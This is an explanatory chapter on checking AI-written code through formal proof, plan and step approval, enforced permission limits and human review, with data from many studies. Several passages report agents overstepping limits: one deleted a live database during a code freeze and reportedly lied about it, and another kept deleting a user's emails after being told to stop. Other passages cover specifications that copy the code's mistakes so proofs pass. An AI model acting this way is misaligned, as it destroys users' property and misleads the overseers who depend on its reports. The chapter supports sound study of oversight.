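A test checks only the inputs someone chose, so tests can miss the shop's rounding fault. A formal specification states the required behaviour in a mathematical language. A proof can then show that a program meets the specification for every valid input, including inputs nobody thought of, but it doesn't cover any behaviour the specification leaves out.

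### Specifying a sort

Take a program that sorts a list of numbers. Its precondition describes the inputs it has to handle, here any finite list of whole numbers. Its postcondition describes what must be true of the result. If the result is the list *b*, a natural first attempt is

*b*[*i*] ≤ *b*[*j*] whenever *i* < *j*

Every correct sorting program meets this condition. So does a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

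The specification must also require the result to contain the same numbers as the input, which is again easy to get wrong. If it requires only that every number in the result appear in the input, the empty list still passes. If it requires every number in the input to appear in the result, the empty list fails, but a program can still turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] and lose the repeated number. The specification should require each number to occur equally often in the input and the result.

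To prove that a program with a loop meets the postcondition, a person or tool needs an invariant, a condition that is true before and after each pass through the loop. Suppose the program sorts a list by moving one number at a time into place among those already sorted. The invariant is that after *k* steps the first *k* numbers are in order and the whole list still contains the original numbers. For lists of every length, the proof shows that the invariant holds at the start, that each step preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition once *k* reaches the length of the list.

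Experts can fail to notice that a specification is too weak. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for finding the elements that two lists share. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, without duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it. It should also have required the result to contain every element that appears in both lists.

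Trying to prove that customers never get back more than they paid would expose the shop's rounding fault. Random tests of the same property could also expose it. But a program that never refunds anything would satisfy this property, and so would one that refunds a mug on day 45.

### What a proof checker leaves for people to read

A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks this makes proofs well suited to language models, because if a model invents a nonsensical step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

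Once a proof succeeds, nobody has to read the code to find out whether it meets the specification. People still have to read the specification to decide whether it describes what they want, and check what the proof assumes, for example about the hardware or other software the program relies on.

Some assumptions appear in the proof as axioms, which the checker accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation lists four such axioms in a set of proofs about SP1, a virtual machine. One is that SP1's memory protection is switched off. A proof that uses an axiom is only as reliable as the axiom, and a contradictory axiom would make every statement provable, including false ones.

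Few teams have proved their code correct against a formal specification because the proofs took so much labour. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each line of code. He argues that for most software, faults have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, partly because users bear much of the cost of faults.

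### Proof and testing on the same project

*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports how many faults each activity found in the SHOLIS project and how much effort each took. SHOLIS is a system for British naval ships that warns the crew when conditions are outside the safe limits for a helicopter to take off or land. It took 19 person-years to develop.

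The team turned more than 4,000 requirements in English into a specification of about 300 pages, written in English and a mathematical notation called Z. The programmers then wrote the code in SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada that tools can analyse.

Engineers proved properties of both the specification and the code. They showed, for example, that the specification defined a result for every permitted input to the critical operations, and that warnings would appear when they should. These proofs were careful written arguments that colleagues reviewed, and tools did only part of the work. For the code, tools generated about 9,000 statements to prove and dealt with about three quarters of them automatically.

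The team found 330 faults in all. *Fault Breakdown* lists each phase's share of the faults and of the total effort. The last column gives the ratio of the two shares for the phases meant mainly to find faults.

| Phase | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) | Faults found per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.25 | 5 | |
| Proof on the specification | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| High-level design | 1.5 | 2 | |
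| Detailed design, code and informal tests | 26.25 | 17 | |
| Unit tests | 15.75 | 25 | 0.63 |
| Integration tests | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Proof on the code | 5.25 | 4.5 | 1.17 |
| System validation tests | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.26 |
| Acceptance tests | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| Other, such as management and training | 8 | 32 | |

Proof on the specification found about 53 faults in roughly half a person-year, while unit tests, which check small parts of the program separately, took nearly five person-years to find about 52. For the same effort, proof found ten times as many faults as unit tests and nearly three times as many as system validation.

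System validation, which tests the complete system, still found more faults than any other checking phase. King and colleagues report that these faults often came from the requirements or from mistakes in translating them into Z. A proof can show that a specification is consistent and covers every case, but such a specification can still describe the wrong behaviour. People therefore found many of the intent faults only when they tried the system.

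The code proofs mostly found problems such as numbers growing too large to store, usually in very unlikely circumstances. They also revealed one serious fault, which a developer reproduced by pressing a few buttons on the test system. Unit tests found faults in two small but critical calculations that the proof tools could not have caught, because they could not handle rounding precisely.

### How far the SHOLIS figures can be trusted

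The order of the phases favours proof on the specification. It was the first phase devoted to checking, so no other phase had already removed the easy-to-find faults. Proof on the code was at a disadvantage because much of the unit testing came before it. King and colleagues examined a few of the other faults that unit tests had found and confirmed that proof on the code would also have exposed them had it come first.

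The SHOLIS researchers also point out that a single commercial project is not an experiment, that 330 faults are too few to settle the matter, and that they had not analysed how serious the faults were. Three of the four worked for Praxis Critical Systems, which developed the SHOLIS software and owned SPARK. The figures count only faults that the team found, so they don't show how many it missed.

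The ratio for proof on the specification also leaves out the effort of writing the specification. King and colleagues excluded it because they would have written the Z specification anyway, but most teams would not. Counting the whole specification phase as proof effort raises that effort from 2.5% to 7.5% and lowers the ratio from 6.4 to 2.1, slightly below the ratio for system validation. This probably overstates the effort due to proof, since the programmers and testers also used the specification.

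One comparison within the project avoids most of these problems. After two teams had reviewed the specification, the engineers worked on their proofs while a separate team studied the specification to write about 300 pages of system tests. Both groups spent similar effort over the same period. The engineers found 50 faults in the specification, and the test writers found four. The test writers were not mainly looking for faults, but they had to understand the specification well enough to say what the system should do.

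King and colleagues think the provers found more because proving forced them to understand the specification more deeply. Of the 32 faults they classify, eleven were contradictions and seven were missing cases, which a proof attempt tends to expose directly. But in ten others, the prover noticed the fault while working out what the Z meant. Six of these described the wrong behaviour, and four left a value unspecified that should have been specified. Provers therefore found nearly a third of the classified faults because they had to read closely, even though the proofs would have gone through.

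If AI agents take over the proving, they may find contradictions and missing cases in the specification, just as the engineers did. But then no person has to work through the specification as closely, so the person who knows what the system is for may never notice that it describes the wrong behaviour.

### Faults outside the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that already had machine-checked proofs. These systems keep copies of data consistent across several computers, which is hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or never.

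By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 faults.

| Where the fault was | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece and failed when it didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | Under some conditions, a tool accepted incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | The specification didn't guarantee that the system carries out each request exactly once |

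The researchers spent more than eight months looking for faults in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such faults. The proofs therefore seem to have worked as intended, and the faults the researchers did find were in the proofs' assumptions.

In the formula for escaped faults, a proof brings the miss rate close to zero for implementation faults in the part it covers and leaves the other miss rates unchanged. All 16 faults that Fonseca and colleagues found were where proved and unproved components meet. These places typically contain only a few hundred lines of code, so a reviewer with limited time could start there. Testing tools that they built for these places automatically detect 13 of the 16 faults.

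The numbers are small, and nobody knows how many faults the researchers missed. They also focused on the source code and the specification, so they may have overlooked faults elsewhere, such as in libraries. SHOLIS had similar gaps. Its proofs relied on device drivers that had no formal specification, and the team had to switch off part of the compiler after finding a fault in it.

### How well people judge formal specifications

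When a proof checks code against a specification, much depends on whether people can tell a good specification from a bad one. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with 62 people in *STL*. Each saw 30 sets of rules for a team in a simplified game of capture the flag. The rules were written in a logic for describing behaviour over time. For each set, participants had to say whether every plan that followed the rules would win, whether some plans could lose, or whether no plan could follow the rules.

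The participants were right 45% of the time on average. With three possible answers, this is better than picking at random. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have been right about half the time.

People approved most of the valid specifications, but also most of those that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, without considering what else the rules permitted. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the first attempt at the sorting specification. It accepts a correctly sorted list, so the reviewer will notice the problem only by asking which wrong results it also accepts.

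Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although many participants preferred it. The length of the specification made no significant difference either. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The exact figure of 45% is weak evidence of how well engineers would check a system they know, because most participants had no background in formal methods, the task was new to all of them, and a mistake cost them 67 cents. The bias towards approval is more likely to apply to such engineers. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with students and researchers who knew a similar logic, and found that these participants also had more trouble recognising mismatches than matches.

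Siu and colleagues recommend showing people examples of the behaviour a specification permits, or asking them to choose between several specifications. TiCoder's questions about single test cases work in a similar way.

### Errors that review finds and proof does not

*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares what human review and proof attempts find in AI-written specifications. Language models wrote specifications and programs for 3,037 programming exercises in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Each specification has two versions of the postcondition, one that describes what makes an answer right and one that a computer can run on test cases. A proof must then show that the two versions agree on every valid input.

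All of these had passed test cases and checks by AI judges. One of the researchers then compared 300 of them with the original exercises and found errors in 21. An attempt to prove the programs correct revealed an error in one more, so 22 of the 300 (7.3%) contained an error. That count includes mistakes in the programs as well as in the specifications.

The 300 exercises had 14 known specification errors. The human reviewer found 12 of them and the proof attempts exposed five, including three that the reviewer also found. This count excludes any errors that both missed.

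In each of the nine cases that only the reviewer caught, a proof had already shown that the two versions of the postcondition agreed. Both versions contained the same misunderstanding of the exercise, so, as with Knight and Leveson's programs, their agreement did not show that they were correct.

One of the errors the reviewer missed was in a formula that looked correct. Lean grouped its symbols differently from how a person would, so no answer could satisfy it. Even a careful reader can easily miss this kind of error, but attempting a proof reveals it immediately.

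The study had one reviewer, who knew Lean, and the exercises came with clear descriptions to compare against, unlike the shop owner's request.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues also trained a model to write specifications. It produced an acceptable one at the first attempt for 65.7% of the exercises, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5, the best of the general models they tested. Experts then reviewed 100 accepted specifications from this model and a smaller one, and found errors in ten. All the errors were in the preconditions, which failed to exclude some inputs that the exercise ruled out. This suggests that reviewers short of time should first check what a generated specification assumes about its inputs.

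### Scoring a specification before there is any code

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. These range from single tests to specifications in special-purpose languages, which are detailed enough for a tool to generate correct code from them. In between are conditions that a program checks as it runs and full specifications for proof. Lahiri considers this a better route to reliable software than improving code generation, because agents already produce more code than people can examine, and the code usually looks right. He objects to the written documents used in spec-driven development because no tool can check code against them.

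Only the user can say whether a specification is right, so Lahiri proposes scoring specifications using examples that pair an input with its correct output. A specification is sound if it accepts every pair. To measure completeness, a program alters the correct outputs, and the score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

Lahiri calls a specification sound if it raises no false alarms and complete if it misses nothing. Barr and colleagues use the two words nearly the other way round.

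Suppose the example for the sorting program is the input [3, 1, 2] with the output [1, 2, 3], and the altered outputs are [1, 3, 2], [1, 2], [1, 2, 4] and the empty list. The first attempt, which requires only that the numbers be in order, accepts the correct output and is therefore sound. But it rejects only [1, 3, 2], so its completeness is 25%. With the added condition that each number occurs equally often in the input and output, it rejects all four altered outputs, and its completeness rises to 100%.

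This kind of scoring exposed the weak specification for shared elements, two more specifications that experts had wrongly labelled, and two that were self-contradictory because of copying mistakes. The check doesn't require a written program, so a team can run it before an agent starts work.

The score depends on the examples and alterations. If no example involves a late return, a refund specification without a time limit can score 100%. Lahiri notes that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and AI make, which is hard to arrange. The method does make the human task easier, because the owner supplies the right answers for particular cases instead of reading formulas.

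Even an incomplete specification can catch faults. Lahiri cites a test on hundreds of real faults in large Java programs, in which conditions written by language models caught one in eight.

### Specifications that copy the code's mistakes

An agent that writes both a program and its specification may describe what the program does instead of what someone asked for. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 correct and 903 wrong. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each wrote a specification for every program from its code and task description, without being told whether the program was correct. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

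A faithful specification should make this proof fail when the program is wrong. For each model, only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that made the proof fail for the right reason. Many of the other specifications contained syntax errors, misstated the task, or were too complicated for the researchers to classify.

A wrong program passed in 185 of 2,709 attempts, or about 7%. In 74 of these cases, the specification was too weak to expose the fault, like the sorting specification that accepts an empty list. In the other 111, the specification reproduced the program's mistake. With GPT-5.5, 27 of the 33 false passes were of this second kind.

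Wrong programs passed in 7% of attempts, and correct programs passed in only 18.5%. Because the benchmark contains nearly twice as many wrong programs as correct ones, wrong programs made up 40% of the 462 passes. That share would be lower for an agent whose code is usually right. Even so, a proof against a specification that the agent wrote after seeing the code is much weaker evidence than the word "proved" implies.

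Showing the models only the code raised the pass rate for correct programs to 22.7%. A specification that mirrors the code is easier to prove, so a team that judges an agent by how many proofs succeed will reward it for copying the code into the specification.

When the models saw only the task and the names and types of the inputs and outputs, without the code, the pass rate fell to 9.3%, because a proof also needs details such as loop invariants that depend on the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried having the models work out the preconditions and postconditions from the task alone before they used the code. This step alone barely changed the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs. With repeated corrections as well, the share of faithful specifications for these programs rose from 25.0% to 29.5%, although GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the corrections than without them.

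The researchers also tested HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons step by step about the program in ordinary language. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and wrong programs, was 0.79 across the three models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The formal methods scored no more than 0.27, but that figure is misleading because it counts a specification as mistaken if it rejects a wrong program for the wrong reason. Counting only passes and failures gives the basic method about 0.56 on the whole benchmark, still well below HoarePrompt.

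The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, and their automatic classification agreed only moderately with human judgment. Stronger models with extended reasoning would probably do better. But the contest problems were described more clearly than most requests agents receive, which should have made faithful specifications easier to write.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

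Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project of this kind so far, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Nearly everyone wants software to have these properties, so the project avoids the problem of unstated wishes. In the process, Claude found faults that had gone undetected for years.

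The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it many generated inputs and watching for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the small programs that pass these inputs to the libraries. They show that each program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't rely on the compiler, but they do rely on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

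The proofs reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) have 900 times as many lines as seL4's. That is too many for anyone to read, but nobody has to read them as long as the checker works and the stated property is the right one.

The property is easy to agree on because a crash is wrong whatever the program is for. It also came from existing tests, so nobody had to ask the libraries' developers what they intended. This may help explain why the project did so much better than the agents in Luu's experiment, which had to choose for themselves what to prove and mostly chose facts unrelated to their mistakes.

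For the same reason, the proofs give little evidence that the libraries do what their users want. A library that reads dates could get every date wrong and still exit normally. Proving the same property for the refund feature would catch none of its three faults, since the program doesn't crash when it pays out two cents too much or accepts a mug on day 45.

Proofs of more specific properties can find faults that a reader misses. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed faults that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. The company first had to define precisely how the system should behave.

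### Will proof replace reading the code?

Kleppmann expects people to stop looking at AI-written code, much as programmers no longer look at compiled machine code. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He accepts that the hard part would then be defining the specification, but expects this to be far quicker than writing proofs by hand.

An agent working from a specification is comparable to a compiler only if the specification settles everything that matters. A compiler starts from a program that already determines what the computer will do. A specification that only rules out crashes leaves almost all the behaviour to the agent, and someone still has to check that behaviour by reading the code or trying the product.

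Specifying more of the behaviour means there is more to read. The SHOLIS program had 14,000 lines of executable statements and 20,000 lines of annotations for the proofs, and the postcondition of one procedure ran to 315 lines. Reading the annotations instead of the code would hardly have saved time. Writing the specification took 5% of the project's effort, not much less than the 7% spent on all the proofs, although the team proved full correctness only for the safety-critical parts.

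In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Claude wrote the proofs, and most of the human work went into the definitions and the statements to prove. People had to review these carefully over dozens of rounds. For a full cryptographic protocol, this can mean checking a thousand lines of Lean, but Succinct still found it much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. Claude also made the review easier by producing a document that showed the formal statements next to their English versions.

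The SHOLIS team proved only selected properties, such as the safety rules, at the top level of the program, where a complete specification would have been unmanageably long. This compromise would suit many projects with agents. The shop owner could do the same with two short statements, that refunds never exceed what the customer paid and that no refund follows a return after day 30. Tests and a look at the finished feature could cover the rest. Neither proof would reveal a conduct fault, such as sending real refunds through the live payment account during testing.

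## Approving plans and supervising a running agent

Somebody has to step in before or during the run to stop an agent from testing its work with real refunds. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes how that person can preview the plan, pause the agent, take over, or confirm steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope.

### What each kind of approval can stop

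Plan approval covers the agent's whole list of steps at once. In stepwise approval, the agent stops before an action, such as running a command or making a payment, and the person allows or refuses it.

| Fault in the shop example | Plan approval | Stepwise approval |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery charge refunded | Can stop it if the plan mentions the charge | Can stop it only if the owner reads the code in the request |
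| No time limit | The owner has to notice what is missing | The same |
| Rounding slip | Too detailed to appear in a plan | Can stop it only if the owner reads the code in the request |
| Real refunds during testing | Can stop it if the plan names the account | Can stop it if the request names the account |

A plan to "test the refund feature" doesn't specify which account the agent will use. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues more generally that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a single action. Stepwise approval can expose such details, but only if the agent asks before it acts. If it asks after an irreversible action, the person is only being notified and can no longer prevent it.

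### The Plan-Then-Execute experiment

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of involvement with 248 people recruited online. Each supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip. The agent's plans were flawed for the first three tasks and correct for the other three. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models, so its success rates are mainly of historical interest.

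The participants were in four groups. The first accepted whatever the agent planned and did. The second could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan. The third could correct each action or replace it with another, and the fourth could change both the plan and the actions.

| What people could change | Average plan quality (1–5) | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% |
| The plan | 3.6 | 47% |
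| The actions | 3.8 | 53% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% |

The overall differences in correct results were not statistically significant, but editing significantly lowered the average quality of the plans. People introduced errors into some plans that had been correct. With automatic execution, the alarm task succeeded 95% of the time with the agent's own plan and 75% of the time when people could edit it.

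Human involvement helped when there was a specific mistake to fix. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. When people edited the plan, the share who got a correct result rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. In the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct its actions raised success from 6% to 23%.

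Neither kind of involvement made people better at knowing when to trust the agent. The study by He and colleagues counted a judgment as correct if someone trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. About half of the judgments were correct in every group. For the three flawed plans, only 3% to 27% were correct, because most people trusted the plans. The researchers suspect that the plans' clear structure made them look right.

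A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. Of 717 runs with a top-rated plan, 235 went wrong. In nearly half of those failures, the agent had filled in a wrong detail for an action.

The main benefit of plan approval may be that reading a plan reminds people of requirements they left out, such as a shop owner's unwritten rule. The experiment couldn't test this because participants received a complete task description and had no wishes of their own.

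### Newer experiments

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Users can edit its plan or take over the browser, and they must approve irreversible actions. Among runs that did not hit technical problems or run out of time, participants working with the agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of what an annual aquarium pass would save. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items, but the agent had added only two.

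The study had no comparison group without these controls, so it doesn't show how many errors they prevented. It does show that people can miss problems even when they have every opportunity to intervene. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later tried an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors in finished runs faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate and were more confident when they missed one.

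Checking an agent's work during a run can save time, because a mistake found halfway through leaves less work to redo. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming the work at intermediate points shortened tasks by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it to checking only at the end.

### How developers supervise agents

Before a run, some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed kept lists of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. They also divided work into small tasks, which left the agent fewer decisions and made the results easier to test.

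The people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched the agent at work and relied instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One found that correcting an agent midway didn't work, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks made watching less necessary. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so these habits may not suit agents that now work for many hours.

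After a run, the developers used four shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed the plan and that passing tests proved the code correct. They skimmed code and summaries for anything odd. When they didn't know the programming language or library, they tended to trust the agent, and one felt safer when two agents gave similar answers.

Checking only the plan is especially risky for conduct faults, because the developer won't learn about anything the agent did that wasn't in the plan.

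Other developers watch more closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step. Anthropic usage data cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

### What a high approval rate proves

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, a habit that its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

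The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully someone reviews an agent's requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are dangerous. A careful person refuses those five and approves 99.5%. A careless person who refuses 30 at random approves 97%, but will usually let all five dangerous ones through. Similarly, people may reject more plans because they read them more closely, or because more of the plans need changing.

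To measure how often people approve dangerous requests, researchers have to plant some and count the refusals. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. However, a person who saw only a few requests might pay more attention to each.

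The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Even so, the testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, which is strong evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, so the 97% covers only the requests that people still see.

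### Rules that nothing enforces

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit committed a conduct fault when it deleted a database that a live service relied on during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system.

In the Replit case, review of the finished code would have come too late to stop the agent from deleting a database. Backups can sometimes restore a database, but they can't recall a payment or a published message. The agent's own account may also be unreliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a news report on the case with a headline about an agent that wiped a database and then lied about it.

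A freeze given only as an instruction fails if the agent doesn't follow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

A rule is binding when something outside the agent blocks the forbidden action. The simplest way to do this is to withhold access, for example by not giving the agent the password for the production database. Yan built a more flexible program that sits between the agent and its tools and blocks whole categories of action, such as deleting or spending. A language model assigns each tool to a category. In simulated bans on each category, the program let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Withholding the password avoids this kind of error,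 as long as the agent can't find another way into the database.

### Rules that people leave open

People also have to be willing to make a firm rule. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's request, and seven went beyond it, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on those that an automated check referred to them. The third set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

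| How people gave permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated check first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because most of its rules postponed the decision until the assistant was running. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions the assistant asked about. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered.

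These figures probably overstate the failures. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad for the help. An action the user knowingly permits is not a conduct fault, even if the original request didn't mention it. The comparison is also not fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules.

People blocked a much larger share here than in Anthropic's test. The actions and participants were different, but how often people had reason to refuse may also matter. Someone who has reason to refuse seven actions out of 18 is more likely to keep reading than someone who sees one dangerous command in a long series of harmless ones.

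### The case for supervision during execution

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to supervise running agents and judge their actions as they happen. Agents can do damaging or irreversible things that a review of their outputs may miss. Testing beforehand can't cover every sequence of actions, because agents are useful precisely when nobody has to spell out the steps.

They also argue that current agents make this job nearly impossible. The user has to pursue a goal and supervise at the same time, while the agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Supervision may also weaken the skills it requires. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are less prepared when they have to step in.

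Approvals could make later agents harder to supervise. If developers train agents on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues propose reserving approval for decisions that need human judgment and grouping related actions so that people can assess them together. People could also write down their own view before seeing the agent's. Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate supervisors and plant known errors to test whether supervisors are paying attention.

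This position paper doesn't test these measures on agents. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test supports the claim about fatigue within a session, but it isn't evidence about skills lost over months. Planted errors may also help only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a series of tasks with a coding agent. The programmers resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing an agent fail doesn't keep people alert for long.

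Better displays don't remove the effort of supervising an agent either. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), eight developers had a live map of the project that showed where the agent was working, and eight others had only a chat window. The developers with the map understood the project about as well as the others, but they trusted the agent less and reported higher mental demand.

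The main drawback of watching an agent work is the time it takes. Someone who has to watch a six-hour run can't do much else, and one participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that following an agent too closely turns its user into "more of a maintainer of AI". An enforced limit only has to be set up once and, unlike a person's attention, doesn't weaken during a long run. So if a supervisor can name a forbidden action in advance, blocking it is a better use of time than watching for it.

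Supervision during the run is most useful for stopping harmful actions that nobody foresaw. The supervisor can make it less critical by having the agent produce drafts, do dry runs and delete files only in ways that can be undone. At the shop, the owner could give the agent access only to a test payment account. A reviewer could still find a mistaken refund, but no money would have left the business.

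## Human review of finished work

When the agent finishes, the refund feature is a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone must approve before they are added to the shop's program. Suppose the owner hires a programmer to review the changes.

The programmer reads the agent's description to find out what the change is for, then reads the new lines to work out what they do. The programmer then checks whether the code does what the owner asked and fits the programmer's idea of how refunds should work. The programmer may also run the program and test it by returning a mug. If everything looks right, the programmer accepts the change. Otherwise, the programmer sends it back to the agent with comments, and someone has to check the corrected version.

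Reading code and running it expose different faults. A reader can follow what the code would do with any order but has to work out the result mentally, while running the program shows the real result, but only for the orders tried. For example, returning one mug from the $10.00 set produces a refund of $3.34, which looks fine, and the extra two cents appear only after the third mug is returned.

The software engineer Addy Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that even the purpose of an agent's change can be hard to establish. A human author has usually thought through the reasons for a change and can answer questions about it. An agent reasons about its work too, but its reasoning rarely reaches the reviewer, who has to reconstruct it. Osmani suggests that agents attach a record of what they were trying to do and which alternatives they ruled out. For the refund feature, a line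 such as "assumed no deadline for returns" would make the missing time limit easy to spot, though an agent can only record the assumptions it notices.

### Detection rates for human-written code

The best-known measurements of code review predate AI agents, so they describe people checking other people's code.

Michael Fagan introduced formal inspections at IBM and described them in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). A team of about four, including the programmer and a moderator, studied the material separately. They then met to go through it in detail, recording faults without trying to fix them. Afterwards the programmer fixed the faults, and the moderator checked the fixes.

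Fagan reported that inspections of the design and code found 82% of the faults recorded during development of a COBOL program of about 4,400 lines at the insurer Aetna. He also found that inspected operating system code had 38% fewer faults over the next seven months of testing than similar code that had gone through less formal walkthroughs.

The 82% is probably higher than a reviewer of finished code could expect. It includes faults found in the design, the inspections came before testing had removed the easy faults, and nobody could count the faults that everyone missed. The inspections were also slow. Fagan's teams covered about 150 lines of code an hour in their meetings, so four people would need nearly seven hours to inspect a thousand lines, or about 27 person-hours, plus preparation. Osmani says an agent can write a thousand lines in less time than it takes to read a paragraph.

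*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1987) reports a controlled experiment on reading and testing code. The 74 participants, 32 of them professional programmers, looked for faults in programs of up to 365 lines, each with six to twelve known faults. When reading, they worked out what each small part of the code did, built up a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification without looking at the code. In structural testing, they chose inputs that would make every statement run.

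| Method used by the professionals | Average faults found | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Functional testing | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Structural testing | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The professionals found the most faults by reading the code, but the students found no more by reading than by functional testing. Reading exposed more faults in how parts of a program exchange information, while functional testing exposed more in the order and conditions under which steps run. Readers also gave the most accurate estimates of how many faults they had found, which helps in deciding whether to keep looking.

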